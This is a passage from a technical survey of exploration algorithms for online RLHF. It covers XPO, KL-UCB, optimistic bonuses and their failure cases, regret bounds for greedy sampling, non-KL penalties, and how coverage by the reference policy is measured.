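XPO, the algorithm that Xie and colleagues propose as a remedy for the failure of online DPO, avoids estimating uncertainty altogether. In each round it draws one response from the current policy and one, ã, from the reference policy π₀. After a person has compared them, it chooses the policy π that minimises

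DPO loss(π) + α · Σᵢ log π(ãᵢ),

where the sum runs over all responses drawn from π₀ so far and α is a small positive number. The extra term rewards the policy for giving less probability to the responses that π₀ tends to write.

This works as optimism because each policy implies a reward function. By the Gibbs formula, π is optimal for the reward (1/η) · log(π(a)/π₀(a)) + c. Comparisons cannot determine the constant c, so we can fix it by requiring that responses from π₀ have an average reward of zero, which gives c = (1/η) · KL(π₀ ‖ π). For every response, the implied reward minus the penalty term (1/η) · log(π(a)/π₀(a)) equals c, so c is also the maximum of the KL-regularised objective under this reward. Lowering log π on responses from π₀ raises KL(π₀ ‖ π), and so raises this maximum. Among policies that fit the comparisons about equally well, XPO therefore picks the one whose implied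 reward allows the largest improvement over π₀.

In the construction where online DPO fails, π₀ hardly ever produces the better response A. If the first comparison is between two Bs, π₀ and π⋆ fit it equally well. B's log-probability is nearly zero under π₀ and about −3η/8 under π⋆, or −19 at η = 50. XPO's extra term favours the policy with the lower value, so any positive α breaks the tie in favour of π⋆, and XPO starts producing A in the second round. If A then loses a comparison, the learner may return to π₀ for a while, but each further B drawn from π₀ again favours π⋆.

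In the lock-in example, where π₀ produces A and B equally often, the extra term does not help, because it encourages a larger reward gap in whichever direction the comparisons already favour. Drawing the second response from π₀ prevents the long wait, since half of all pairs are then mixed, whatever the value of η. Xie and colleagues stress the importance of this choice, writing that if both responses came from the current policy, the algorithm could fail to explore at large η even with a reference policy that covers all good responses.

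They prove that after T rounds the best policy so far is within about √(C · log|Π| / T) of the optimum, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. This ignores logarithmic factors and a factor that is exponential in the size of the rewards. Reaching accuracy ε therefore takes about C · log|Π| / ε² comparisons. The constant C, called coverability, measures how well a single data distribution can cover all candidate policies at once. It is the smallest number such that some distribution gives every response at least 1/C of the probability that any candidate policy gives it.

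With two responses, C is at most 2, because the uniform distribution gives each a probability of one half. Earlier guarantees used the corresponding number for π₀, which in the construction above is about exp(η/8), or 518 at η = 50 and 268,000 at η = 100. The bound for XPO contains no such factor, but C can still be very large if the candidate policies favour many different responses. The theorem also requires the optimal policy to be one of the candidates.

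XPO can find responses that the initial model π₀ makes extremely rare, but not ones that π₀ never produces, because Xie and colleagues assume that every candidate policy keeps a bounded probability ratio to π₀. Under that assumption, their description of XPO as exploring outside the support of the initial model is not literally true.

XPO needs only a one-line change to existing code for online DPO, but finding the exact minimum of its objective is harder. For policies of the Gibbs form with a linear reward, the DPO loss is convex in the weights and the added term is concave, so the sum can have several local minima. Xie and colleagues expect optimisation to get harder as η grows, and note that the objective becomes convex when regularisation is very strong. XPO is meant for large η, where online DPO can fail, but this is also where a developer is least likely to find the exact minimum that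 XPO's guarantee requires.

### An upper confidence bound on the reward

The 2025 method of Zhao and colleagues, KL-UCB, adds the bonus to each response separately. In every round the learner draws a single response from its policy, observes a noisy numerical reward and refits the reward function by least squares. The next policy is

π(a|x) ∝ π₀(a|x) · exp(η · [R̂(x, a) + b(x, a)]),

where the bonus b(x, a) is the uncertainty U(x, a) times a constant w, capped at 1. The constant w is just large enough that, with high probability, R̂ + b is at least as large as the true reward R⋆ for every prompt and response. The same policy explores and counts towards the regret, so the learner pays for its exploration, unlike in the scheme with an enhancer.

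Zhao and colleagues prove that total regret is at most of order η · d · log(N·T), where N is the number of candidate reward functions and d is their eluder dimension. The quadratic relation between error and regret is essential to the proof, but it is not enough by itself. It bounds the regret by η times the average squared error, with the average taken under the Gibbs policy for a reward somewhere between the estimate and the truth. The learner's data come from its own policy, which can be very different.

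In the lock-in example, suppose a greedy learner knows B's reward exactly but underestimates A's by 1. At η = 20, its regret is 0.5 per round. It hardly ever produces A, so its reward estimate looks almost perfect on the data it collects. The average squared error under its own policy is only 0.000045, and η times this is 0.0009, far below the regret.

Optimism excludes this case. If R̂ + b is never below R⋆, all errors are overestimates, and a response with a larger overestimate gets more probability as the reward moves from R⋆ to R̂ + b. The average squared error is then highest under the learner's own policy, which gives

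regret in a round ≤ η · E[(R̂ + b − R⋆)²] ≤ 4η · E[b²],

with the expectation over responses that the learner itself produces. Since b is at most w·U, the sum of b² over all rounds is at most about w² times the eluder dimension.

Earlier analyses of optimistic learners arrived at 2·E[b] instead. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the bonuses over T rounds is at most √(T · S), where S is the sum of their squares, which gives the √T rate. In the two-feature example, with w = 1 and a million rounds, S is about 27. The earlier bound on the regret is then 2 · √(27 million), or about 10,500, and the new one is about 110η. At η = 10 the new bound is nearly ten times smaller, but above η ≈ 95 the older bound is smaller. Both bounds hold for the same algorithm, so under weak regularisation the logarithmic rate takes more rounds to help, but the regret still grows no faster than √T.

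For linear rewards, the eluder dimension contains a factor of log T, so the bound grows somewhat faster than log T. Zhao and colleagues also extend the result to problems where the learner makes H decisions in a row, each affecting the next situation, with an extra factor of H² in the bound.

The method is difficult to implement for a language model. To compute the bonus for each possible response, the learner would have to find the two plausible reward functions that differ most on that response. It would then have to sample from a policy with these bonuses in the exponent. Zhao and colleagues assume that the learner can do both.

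They also assume numerical rewards, and remark that known techniques readily extend their results to comparisons. This takes some care because a comparison never reveals the reward of a single response. A bonus therefore has to measure a response's uncertainty relative to some baseline, and two papers from 2025 show how the choice of baseline can go wrong.

### A bonus that cancels out

Computing a bonus for each response is too expensive for language models, so several algorithms build optimism into the fitting of the reward model. They choose the reward function R that maximises

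log-likelihood of the comparisons + κ · max_π J(π; R),

where J(π; R) is the KL-regularised objective with R in place of the true reward and κ is a positive weight. The second term favours reward functions under which some policy would do very well. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that in this form the bonus has no effect on the policy at all.

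Their Lemma 3.1 has a short proof. The Gibbs policy attains the maximum value, (1/η) · log E[exp(ηR(a))], where the expectation is over responses from π₀. As in DPO, one can write the reward in terms of the policy, R(a) = (1/η) · log(π(a)/π₀(a)). The exponential then becomes π(a)/π₀(a), whose average over π₀ is the sum of π(a) over all responses, which is 1. Its logarithm is zero, so the bonus is zero for every policy and only the ordinary DPO loss remains.

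The bonus fails because it depends on the overall level of the rewards. For example, with two responses, a uniform π₀ and η = 2, rewards of 1 and 0 earn a bonus of 0.717κ. Subtracting 0.717 from both rewards reduces the bonus to zero without changing the policy or the fit to the comparisons. A learner can therefore increase the bonus without limit by raising all rewards by the same amount. The DPO formula prevents this by fixing the rewards at the level where the bonus is always zero.

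The bonus returns if the level of the reward is instead fixed so that responses from π₀ have an average reward of zero. Rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 then get a bonus of 0.217κ, while two equal rewards get none, so the bonus favours moving away from π₀. XPO uses this bonus. The lemma therefore shows that optimism based on comparisons needs a baseline, and it does not affect methods that have one. Li and colleagues accept that the existing algorithms explore as their developers implemented them. SELM, for example, subtracts the reward of a response drawn from π₀, which leaves the same term as in XPO.

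They object that these fixes work only for the KL penalty used here. With other measures of distance from π₀, the bonus without a baseline can do harm. For the forward KL divergence, KL(π₀ ‖ π), the bonus becomes the average of log(π(a)/π₀(a)) over responses from π₀. Apart from a constant, this is XPO's term with the opposite sign. It is largest when π equals π₀, so it pulls the learner back towards π₀. The paper's abstract says this also happens under the usual KL penalty, but Lemma 3.1 shows only that the bonus has no effect in that case.

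As a repair, Li and colleagues propose a family of bonuses that satisfy an explicit condition: the more often past policies have sampled a response, the less the bonus should push its probability up. Since nobody can compute the combined distribution of all past policies, they use π₀ in its place. For the usual KL penalty, the simplest member of the family is

−κ · Σₐ π₀(a) · π(a),

a penalty on the overlap between the policy and the reference. Moving a little probability onto a response costs κ·π₀(a), which is much for a common response and almost nothing for a rare one. Other members replace −π(a) with another decreasing function of π(a), such as 1/π(a), and XPO's −log π(a) also qualifies. The learner can estimate the bonus from responses it already has. In practice, Li and colleagues apply it only to rejected responses, so that it does not lower the probability of preferred ones.

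The weakness of this version of the bonus is that it uses π₀ in place of the past policies. A response that is rare under π₀ gets the same encouragement whether people have never compared it or have compared it ten thousand times. If π₀ is uniform, the overlap is the same for every policy and the bonus vanishes, however unevenly the comparisons cover the responses. It would do nothing in the lock-in example. The condition concerns which direction the bonus pushes in, and Li and colleagues do not derive a regret bound from it.

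### Comparing the wrong pairs

A bonus with a sensible baseline can still fail if the learner collects the wrong comparisons. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show this for VPO, an algorithm by Cen and colleagues. VPO uses the bonus above but measures rewards relative to the average reward of a fixed calibration policy. It draws both responses in each pair from its current policy.

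The hard instance has no prompts and three responses. Response a₀ has reward 1, and a₁ and a₂ have reward 0. The reference policy is uniform, and the calibration policy always produces a₀. With rewards between 0 and 1, training can go wrong as follows:

1. The first policy is uniform, so with probability (2/3)² = 4/9 the first pair does not contain a₀.
2. The likelihood then depends only on the difference between the rewards of a₁ and a₂, and the bonus alone decides the reward of a₀.
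3. The bonus is the best attainable value minus the reward of a₀. It is largest if a₀ gets reward 0 and the better of a₁ and a₂ gets reward 1.
4. The Gibbs policy of this estimate produces a₀ with probability at most 1/(2 + e^η), or about 2 in a billion at η = 20. The next pair almost certainly contains only a₁ and a₂, and the learner is back at step 2.

With probability at least 4/(9e), or about 16 per cent, this continues up to round ½ · e^η (243 million at η = 20), and the learner stays at least ½ below the optimum throughout. The bonus correctly treats a₁ and a₂ as uncertain relative to a₀ and makes the learner produce them more often, but comparing them with each other does not reduce that uncertainty.

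Poor coverage cannot explain this failure, since π₀ produces a₀ a third of the time. But the choice of calibration policy matters a great deal. The proof covers every calibration policy that gives a₀ more than half of its probability and splits the rest equally, so the result concerns learners whose calibration policy already favours the best response but who never sample from that policy.

The natural correction is to draw the second response from the baseline. According to Li and Yan, XPO and SELM in effect do this with π₀ as the baseline, but it is still inefficient in a second instance. There, the reference policy nearly always produces a₀, which has reward 0. It produces a₁ and a₂ with probability 1/κ each, and their rewards are r and r − 2 for some large r. Almost every comparison is between a₀ and one of the better responses, and a₀ almost always loses. After a run of these results,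 the learner gives a₁ and a₂ the same maximal reward and produces them equally often, although it should strongly prefer a₁.

Li and Yan prove that, with a small constant probability, this lasts for min(κ, e^r/2) rounds. Their proof guarantees a shortfall of at least 0.01, but the identity for KL-regularised regret gives about 1 − (log 2)/η when a₀ is negligible, or 0.93 at η = 10. With κ = 10,000 and r = 10, the delay is 10,000 rounds. Unlike the delay for VPO, it doesn't grow with η. The delay requires both a reference policy that rarely produces good responses and very large rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the instance does not exist.

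### A moving baseline

Li and Yan's own algorithm updates the baseline in every round. The new policy is optimistic relative to the previous one, and the next comparison is between one response from each.

This resolves both instances. In the first, suppose the current policy produces only a₁ and a₂. The most optimistic reward function gives a₀ the highest possible reward relative to that policy, because no comparison contradicts this. The next policy therefore produces a₀, and people compare it with a₁ or a₂. In the second instance, once the learner produces a₁ and a₂ equally often, half of its pairs contain both, and people prefer a₁ in 88 per cent of them.

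The resulting regret bound, converted to η, is of order

κ^(1/η) · T^((1+η)/(1+2η)),

times a polynomial in the number of responses, the largest reward and log T, plus a smaller term. The parameter κ now describes how far the reference policy departs from human preferences in general: if people strongly prefer one response to another, π₀ may make the preferred one at most κ times rarer. The dependence on κ is mild when η is large. With κ = 10,000 and η = 10, the factor is 2.5, whereas the lower bound for the protocol with a fixed reference grows in proportion to κ.

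The regret bound grows faster than √T, and strong regularisation makes it worse. The exponent of T is 0.52 at η = 10, 0.67 at η = 1 and 0.92 at η = 0.1, so the bound is close to linear when the policy has to stay near the reference. The quadratic relation suggests that strong regularisation should help, since small reward errors add the least regret at small η, and the logarithmic bound for KL-UCB also improves as η falls. The faster growth may therefore come from the proof rather than the problem. Li and Yan nevertheless conjecture that it is unavoidable if all exponential factors are to be removed when the feedback consists of comparisons, because the pull of the reference policy slows the learning of human preferences. They leave open whether their own rate is optimal.

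The bound also applies only to a problem without prompts in which every response has a separate reward. A bound that is polynomial in the number of responses is useful for a few dozen options, but a language model can write too many responses for it to help. Extending it would require a reward model that shares information between responses, as in the linear setting of Xiong and colleagues, whose enhancer already measures the uncertainty of each response relative to another response.

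## The case that greedy sampling explores enough by itself

The bonuses in these algorithms take a lot of computation for a language model, and a badly chosen baseline can make them useless. Wu and colleagues argue that a KL-regularised learner doesn't need them. In their loop, people compare one response from the greedy policy with one from π₀. They prove that the learner's KL-regularised regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, T, under both the Bradley–Terry model and a general preference model. For general preferences, this was the first logarithmic bound. The best earlier guarantee, for an optimistic algorithm, corresponded to √T. Kang also bounds temperature-zero regret by a constant without using a bonus, but that regret measures a different loss.

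### How far a Gibbs policy can move

The argument rests on the fact that, with rewards between 0 and 1, a Gibbs policy keeps every response's probability within a factor of e^η of its reference probability. By the Gibbs formula, the ratio π_R(a|x) / π₀(a|x) equals exp(ηR(x, a)) / Z_R(x). The numerator lies between 1 and e^η. So does Z_R(x), because it is the average of exp(ηR(x, a)) over responses drawn from π₀. The ratio therefore lies between 1/e^η and e^η. Under a general preference model, the exponent contains a probability instead of a reward, and the same bounds hold because a probability also lies between 0 and 1.

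Any two candidate policies are then within a factor of e^(2η) of each other on every response, since each is within a factor of e^η of π₀. At η = 1, e^(2η) is about 7.4. Two policies nearly reach this bound on a response that is rare under π₀ if one policy's reward function gives that response 1 and all others 0, and the other's does the reverse. If there are only two responses, equally likely under π₀, the factor never exceeds e^η.

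In an ordinary bandit this ratio can be infinite, because one candidate policy may always play an arm that another never plays.

The limit on the ratio replaces the step for which KL-UCB needed optimism. A round's regret is bounded by the squared error averaged over the Gibbs policy of some reward between the estimate and the truth. Without optimism, this error can be larger than the error under the learner's own policy, but at most e^(2η) times as large, because both policies are candidates.

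In the lock-in example, where the learner underestimates the better response A by 1, strong regularisation makes the mistake much easier to detect from the learner's own data. At η = 1 the learner still produces A in 38 per cent of its draws, so the average squared error on its own responses is 0.38. At η = 20, where regularisation is weaker, that error is only 0.000045.

### The bound for greedy sampling

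Wu and colleagues conclude that with high probability the regret over T rounds is at most of order

e^η · d · log(N·T),

where N is the number of candidate reward or preference functions and d is their eluder dimension. They define d for pairs of responses, so it measures how long new comparisons can keep surprising the learner.

The proof uses the same uncertainty that an optimistic learner would compute, but the algorithm doesn't need to compute it. For every pair of responses, the data leave a margin of error around the estimated reward difference, and the squared margin bounds the squared error. The limit on the ratio turns an average over the in-between policy into an average over the pairs that the learner collects. Along any sequence of collected pairs, the squared margins add up to at most about d · log(N·T).

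This bound grows with T at the same rate as the one for KL-UCB, but omitting the bonus introduces a factor exponential in η. The theorem gives this factor as e^η, but the proof in the appendix gives larger ones, η · e^(2η) for the Bradley–Terry model and a sum containing η³ · e^(9η) for general preferences. Wu and colleagues do not know whether any such factor is necessary.

### A proof without the eluder dimension

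A rich class of reward functions can have an eluder dimension so large that the bound is useless. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, remove the eluder dimension from the bound. They first analyse KL-UCB without its bonus, a greedy learner that fits numerical rewards by least squares. The proof has three steps.

The first step uses the quadratic relation to bound the regret in round t by η · Sₜ, where Sₜ is the average squared error of the current estimate R̂ₜ under the in-between policy.

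The second step bounds Sₜ with the data from all earlier rounds. R̂ₜ fits these data at least as well as the true reward R⋆ does, because least squares chose it from a class that contains R⋆. A candidate that differed much from R⋆ on the responses observed so far would almost certainly fit them worse than R⋆. Wang and colleagues make this precise. Except with a small probability δ,

Σᵢ E_πᵢ[(R̂ₜ − R⋆)²] ≤ 72 · log(2N·T³/δ),

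where the sum runs over the t − 1 earlier rounds and πᵢ is the policy the learner used in round i. The right-hand side does not depend on t. The error of R̂ₜ, averaged over all earlier policies, must therefore fall like 1/t.

None of those policies is the in-between policy, but each of them is within a factor of e^(2η) of it. Sₜ is therefore at most e^(2η) times the error under π₁, and also at most e^(2η) times the error under π₂, and so on for every earlier round. Averaging these inequalities gives

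Sₜ ≤ 72 · e^(2η) / (t − 1) · log(2N·T³/δ).

The third step adds up the rounds. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/(T − 1) is at most 1 + log T, so the total regret is at most of order

η · e^(2η) · log T · log(N·T/δ).

The proof by Wang and colleagues avoids the eluder dimension because it only needs the error to be small on average over the responses that past policies produced. This is enough because the new policy can't put much weight on responses to which all the old ones gave very little. The older analysis instead measures, in each round, how uncertain the learner is about the individual response it is about to draw, and then allows for the worst possible sequence of these uncertainties.

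The eluder dimension can be far larger than log N. Suppose a prompt has a million responses, all equally likely under π₀, and the learner knows that exactly one has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0. There are a million candidate reward functions, so log N is about 14. The eluder dimension is about a million, because any untried response could still be the one with reward 1.

At η = 1 the learner hardly needs to find the good response, because even the optimal policy produces it only 2.7 times in a million draws. A learner that favours the wrong response falls short by 0.0000017 a round, or 1.7 over a million rounds. At η = 20, the optimal policy produces the good response 99.8 per cent of the time, and the shortfall from the same mistake is 0.998 a round. The factor e^(2η) has to allow for such cases.

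The new bound still depends on the size of the class through log N. If the reward model gives each of K responses its own free score, log N grows in proportion to K, so a learner that cannot generalise gains much less from the new proof. The constants are also loose. For the example with a million responses, with η = 1, a million rounds and δ = 0.05, the explicit bound is about 465,000, although the true loss cannot exceed 1.7. An inequality elsewhere in the paper shows that no Gibbs policy can lose more than η/2 a round when rewards lie between 0 and 1, which limits the total to 500,000 whatever the learner does. The theorem is therefore useful for understanding how regret grows over very long runs, but gives little information about its size in a run of realistic length.

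### From numerical rewards to comparisons

Wang and colleagues then apply the same three steps to the comparison algorithm of Wu and colleagues. Because comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, both proofs measure the error on each response relative to the average error on responses from π₀. The first step becomes

regret in a round ≤ η · E[(error in the estimated difference R(a¹) − R(a²))²],

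with a¹ from the in-between policy and a² from π₀.

The algorithm collects almost the same kind of pair, with a¹ from the greedy policy and a² from the baseline policy π₀. Only a¹ needs the limit on the ratio. Because π₀ supplies half of all the responses that people read, this sampling also rules out the failure of VPO, which measured rewards relative to a response that it almost never compared with anything.

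The logistic function adds another complication, because the learner estimates the probability of a choice from the data and has to convert it into a reward difference. For differences between −1 and 1, the error in the difference can be about five times the error in the probability. This raises the constant in the final bound from 72 to about 177, but the order remains η · e^(2η) · log T · log(N·T/δ).

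General preferences require a new first step, because there the learner's shortfall depends on an opponent that adapts to its policy. Against a copy of itself, every policy wins half of the time and the two KL penalties cancel, so the value of the game is ½. The shortfall G is then the amount an opponent gains by switching from a copy of the learner's policy π̂ to the best response π̃. Wang and colleagues show that

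G = (1/η) · KL(π̂ ‖ π̃),

which is the identity from the reward case with the best response in place of the optimal policy.

According to the learner's own estimate, switching gains nothing, because π̂ is already the best response to itself. Any real gain must come from errors in the estimate. Let ε be the typical error (the root mean square) in the predicted choice probabilities for pairs from π̂ and π₀, and let D measure the distance between π̂ and π̃. The gain is then at most D · ε. The KL penalty also limits the distance in terms of the gain, since D² ≤ 2η · e^η · G. Putting the two together gives G ≤ √(2η · e^η · G) · ε, and therefore

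G ≤ 2η · e^η · ε².

The shortfall is again quadratic in the error, even though there is no reward function. Averaging over past rounds as before shows that total regret is at most of order η · e^(3η) · log T · log(N·T/δ). The earlier bound by Wu and colleagues contained e^(9η) because their proof bounded the change in the opponent's policy through a chain of inequalities, several of which added a factor of e^η.

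In all the proofs for comparisons, the exploration comes from π₀. Suppose the learner took both responses from π₀ in every round. The in-between policy is within a factor of e^η of π₀, whereas two Gibbs policies may differ by a factor of e^(2η). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the same argument would therefore give this passive learner a smaller bound, of order η · e^η · log T · log(N·T/δ). Sampling from π₀ would not add to its regret, because KL-regularised regret counts only the policy the learner has built.

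An offline theorem by Wu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. If a learner fits its model once, to a fixed set of comparisons that covers the responses of π₀, it needs a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε for its greedy policy to come within ε of the optimum. The bounds for greedy sampling thus show that collecting data with the greedy policy does limited harm when η is small, but not that its data are better than data from π₀. The case for greedy sampling is stronger with numerical rewards, because every response the learner produces counts towards its regret, so a learner that kept sampling from π₀ would lose the same amount in every round.

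### Two small simulations

Both groups compare greedy sampling with optimism on artificial problems. In the simulation by Wu and colleagues, each prompt is a random list of five numbers between 0 and 1, and the responses are six fixed lists of the same kind. For the Bradley–Terry model, the reward is a weighted sum of the products of prompt and response features. The optimistic learner adds a bonus for features that its data cover poorly, measured relative to the average response from π₀. It multiplies this bonus by 0.3 or 0.5, and a multiplier of 0 would give greedy sampling. The regularisation parameter η is 1, and the results are averages over five runs.

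Total regret grew at a very similar rate for greedy sampling and both versions of optimism. Greedy sampling's regret was slightly higher, which Wu and colleagues attribute to its larger constant. They also ran greedy sampling alone at η = 1, 2 and 3 and report that it converged each time.

These results fit the theory, but the problem is easy. At η = 1, with rewards between 0 and 1, the greedy policy keeps trying all six responses. The simulated rewards may have covered a wider range. Each is a sum of 25 products of three random numbers between 0 and 1, so without rescaling it would average about 3, and the best and worst responses to a prompt would typically differ by about 2. The effective regularisation would then be weaker than η = 1 suggests, though still strong.

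The comparison under general preferences is less informative because it tests greedy sampling only against two close variants of itself. Wu and colleagues considered the earlier optimistic method, which searches for the most uncertain second policy, too demanding to implement. Their substitute draws one or three candidates from the greedy policy and shows people the best of them as the second response. A single candidate is just another draw from the greedy policy. Choosing the best of three favours responses that the current estimate already ranks highly, which need not be the uncertain ones.

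Wang and colleagues found the opposite ranking on a problem with three prompts, three responses, five candidate reward functions and numerical rewards. Over 5,000 rounds and ten runs, greedy sampling had substantially lower regret than KL-UCB at small and moderate η. KL-UCB did better only when regularisation was weak.

The size of the bonus may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues analyse a version of KL-UCB that multiplies its uncertainty by √(16 · log(2N·T/δ)), which is about 15 in their set-up if δ is 0.05. The multipliers in the other simulation, 0.3 and 0.5, are far smaller, although the two measures of uncertainty are not identical. A bonus as large as the theory requires can make the learner keep choosing poor responses long after the data have shown that they are poor. If Wang and colleagues used the theoretical value in their simulation, the two results are compatible, because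 a small bonus can help slightly and a large one can do more harm than good. Neither simulation involves a language model or a class of reward functions large enough to make exploration difficult.

### Penalties other than KL

The proofs so far depend on the Gibbs formula, which holds only for the KL penalty. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, ask whether the fast rates do too. They use a general preference model in which each response has a list φ of d known features, and people prefer a¹ to a² with probability

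μ(φ(a¹)ᵀ Θ φ(a²)).

Here μ is a known increasing function, such as the logistic function, and Θ is an unknown matrix that changes sign when transposed. Swapping the two responses therefore changes the sign of the expression inside μ, which makes the two probabilities add up to 1.

The model allows circular preferences. For example, suppose there are two features, three responses lie at equal angles on a circle of radius 1, and Θ has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). With the logistic function, each response beats the next one around the circle in 70 per cent of comparisons, so no response is best.

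Lee and colleagues allow any penalty that is strongly convex, meaning roughly that it curves upwards at least as much as some parabola. If the learner plays the equilibrium of its estimated game, its shortfall is at most a constant times

(1 + c · η) · E[‖(Θ − Θ̂) φ‖²],

where φ comes from the learner's own responses, Θ̂ is its estimate of Θ and c depends on μ and on the curvature of the penalty. The proof resembles the one Wang and colleagues give for general preferences. The opponent's gain is limited by how far it moves its policy, and the curvature of the penalty limits how far it can move for a given gain. The quadratic relation therefore comes from the curvature, and the Gibbs formula is not needed for it.

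The formula also contains no exponential factor in η, but a bound on total regret still requires the estimation error to shrink. In the KL proofs, the limit on the ratio ensures this by keeping every response in play. Other penalties may not do so. Tsallis entropy, for example, can produce sparse policies, which concentrate on a few responses. Lee and colleagues instead assume feature coverage, which adds a positive constant C_min that depends on the available responses. This has a similar role to the varied features that allow a greedy learner to succeed in linear contextual bandits. Up to further logarithmic factors, the regret of greedy sampling is then at most of the order of the smaller of

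η · d⁴ · (log T)² / C_min and d² · √T / √C_min.

The bound grows steeply with d. With 100 features, a million rounds, and η, C_min and all other constants set to 1, the smaller expression is ten million. A greedy learner can't lose more than 1 a round here, or a million in total, so the bound is uninformative for a run of that length. For problems with many features, Lee and colleagues propose a different algorithm, Explore-Then-Commit, which deliberately explores for an initial phase and then keeps the policy it has learned. Its regret grows like √(η · r · T) / C_min², where 2r is the largest rank that Θ may have. This grows faster with T than the bound for greedy sampling, but it doesn't have the factor d⁴. So when there are many features and the responses cover them well, Explore-Then-Commit has the better guarantee over realistic runs.

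Wu, Shi, Yang and Shen, who wrote the original paper on greedy sampling, return to the question in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026). An f-divergence measures the distance between two policies as the average of f(π(a)/π₀(a)) over responses from π₀, for some convex function f. Setting f(u) = u · log u gives the KL divergence. One of their algorithms uses how sensitive the optimal policy is to changes in the reward.

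A short calculation shows why sensitivity is a natural guide to sampling. Let s(a) be the rate at which the probability of response a rises with its own reward, before the policy is rescaled to add up to 1. For small reward errors Δ(a), the regret is then approximately

½ · Σₐ s(a) · (Δ(a) − Δ̄)²,

where Δ̄ is the average error weighted by s. Errors matter most on responses with high sensitivity, so the learner needs its most accurate estimates there.

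Greedy sampling suits the KL penalty partly because the optimal policy's sensitivity to reward errors, s(a), is proportional to the policy itself. Under this penalty, s(a) equals η · π⋆(a), and the formula reduces to η/2 times the variance of the error under π⋆. Errors therefore matter most on responses that the optimal policy produces often, and a greedy learner with a roughly correct estimate already samples these in about the right proportions. Under the chi-squared penalty, with f(u) = (u − 1)²/2, s(a) is instead η · π₀(a) for every response that the optimal policy still produces, so errors count in proportion to the reference probability. A learner that drew all its data from its own policy would then undersample responses that are common under π₀ but have low estimated rewards.

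### What the guarantees assume

The proofs of the logarithmic bounds by Wu and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues use the same assumptions, each at a specific point. Realisability is needed where the fitted function has to match the data at least as well as the true function does. If the true function is not among the candidates, the best fit can keep a constant error however many comparisons the learner collects, and the 1/t decline in the second step stops. Lee and colleagues similarly assume that their bilinear model is correct.

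Bounded rewards keep the likelihood ratio finite. If rewards could differ by up to B instead of 1, the factor e^(2η) would become e^(2ηB). For comparisons, larger reward differences also fall where the logistic function is flatter, so people's choices reveal less about their exact size. Lee and colleagues bound the features and the matrix Θ for a similar reason.

The proofs also assume that the fit and the policy update are exact. Under general preferences, the policy has no explicit formula. Wu and colleagues computed it in their simulation by repeatedly applying the equilibrium condition to a policy until the policy stopped changing. This is simple with six responses, but a developer training a language model can only approximate the result.

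The averaging over past rounds requires prompts to come from the same distribution in every round, since otherwise a small error on old prompts need not mean a small error on new ones. It also requires a fixed reference policy π₀. Every policy the learner has used is then a reweighted version of π₀, so π₀ cancels when the proof compares any two of them, and preference data from the first round still contributes to the estimate in the last.

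## The case that the reference policy's coverage decides

A third view is that the reference policy π₀ matters more than greedy updates or exploration bonuses. Even a learner without bonuses soon collects the comparisons it needs if π₀ produces good responses reasonably often. If good responses almost never come from π₀, the learner has to wait a very long time or find them some other way.

Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that language models often start with good coverage. In open-ended conversation, sampling several responses from π₀ and keeping the one with the highest reward is competitive with a carefully tuned PPO model. Reference models can also solve most of the mathematics problems in some tests when allowed several attempts. If good responses had a probability of one in a million, several samples would almost never include one.

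### Measuring coverage

Papers define coverage in different ways, and the definitions can give values that differ by a factor of a hundred. Suppose a prompt has three responses, A, B and C, with rewards 1, ½ and 0. The reference policy produces A with probability 1 per cent, and B and C with probability 49.5 per cent each.

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) measures coverage by the largest value of π⋆(a)/π₀(a) over all responses. This is roughly the number of draws from π₀ needed to find a response that the optimal policy π⋆ relies on. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) averages the same ratio over responses drawn from π⋆, so a large ratio on a response that π⋆ seldom produces has little effect on the average.

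Zhao and colleagues give a stricter ratio that allows any policy in place of π⋆, including one that always produces A. But their main results use a coefficient D², which compares reward functions instead of policies. D² is the largest possible ratio between two candidate reward functions' squared disagreement on a single response and their average squared disagreement on responses from π₀. Comparisons depend only on reward differences, so the calculation below subtracts from each disagreement its average under π₀.

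In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) compare how much the features of responses vary under π⋆ and π₀. Their coefficient is the smallest number C such that, in every direction of feature space, the variance under π⋆ is at most C times the variance under π₀.

| Coefficient | η = 1 | η = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio π⋆/π₀ | 2.0 | 75 |
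| Average ratio under π⋆ | 1.07 | 56 |
| Largest ratio for any policy | 100 | 100 |
| D², a separate score for each response | 99 | 99 |
| D², one shared feature | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Feature variance, one shared feature | 0.99 | 0.71 |

The last two rows assume the learner knows that the reward is a weight times a feature, but doesn't know the weight. The feature equals 1 for A, ½ for B and 0 for C. The learner can then learn the weight by comparing B with C, and so work out the reward of A even if it has never seen A. At η = 10, π⋆ produces A 75 times as often as π₀ does, yet pairs from π₀ carry more information about the weight than pairs from π⋆. So a reference policy can cover the reward function well even if it covers the optimal policy badly.

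The largest ratio has a simple upper limit. For rewards between 0 and 1, the greedy proofs already limit it to e^η, and no response can have a probability above 1. Therefore

π_R(a)/π₀(a) ≤ min(e^η, 1/π₀(a)).

For response A, the second limit is the lower of the two once η exceeds log 100, or about 4.6. At η = 10 the exponential limit is 22,026, but the ratio can't exceed 100. For a response that π₀ produces with probability one in a million, the exponential limit is the lower one until η reaches about 13.8.

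### Where the second response comes from

In the two-response example of lock-in, drawing the second response from a uniform π₀ instead of the current policy cuts the wait for a comparison between A and B from about 11,000 rounds to two. The reduction is smaller when π₀ is less uniform.

Suppose π₀ produces A with probability q and the current policy produces A with probability p. A pair with one response from each is mixed with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), which is about q when p is close to zero. The average waits below again assume that η = 20 and that A's estimated reward is 0.5 below B's.

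| Probability of A under π₀ | Both from current policy | One from each | Both from π₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11,014 rounds | 2 | 2 |
| 1% | 1.1 million | 100 | 51 |
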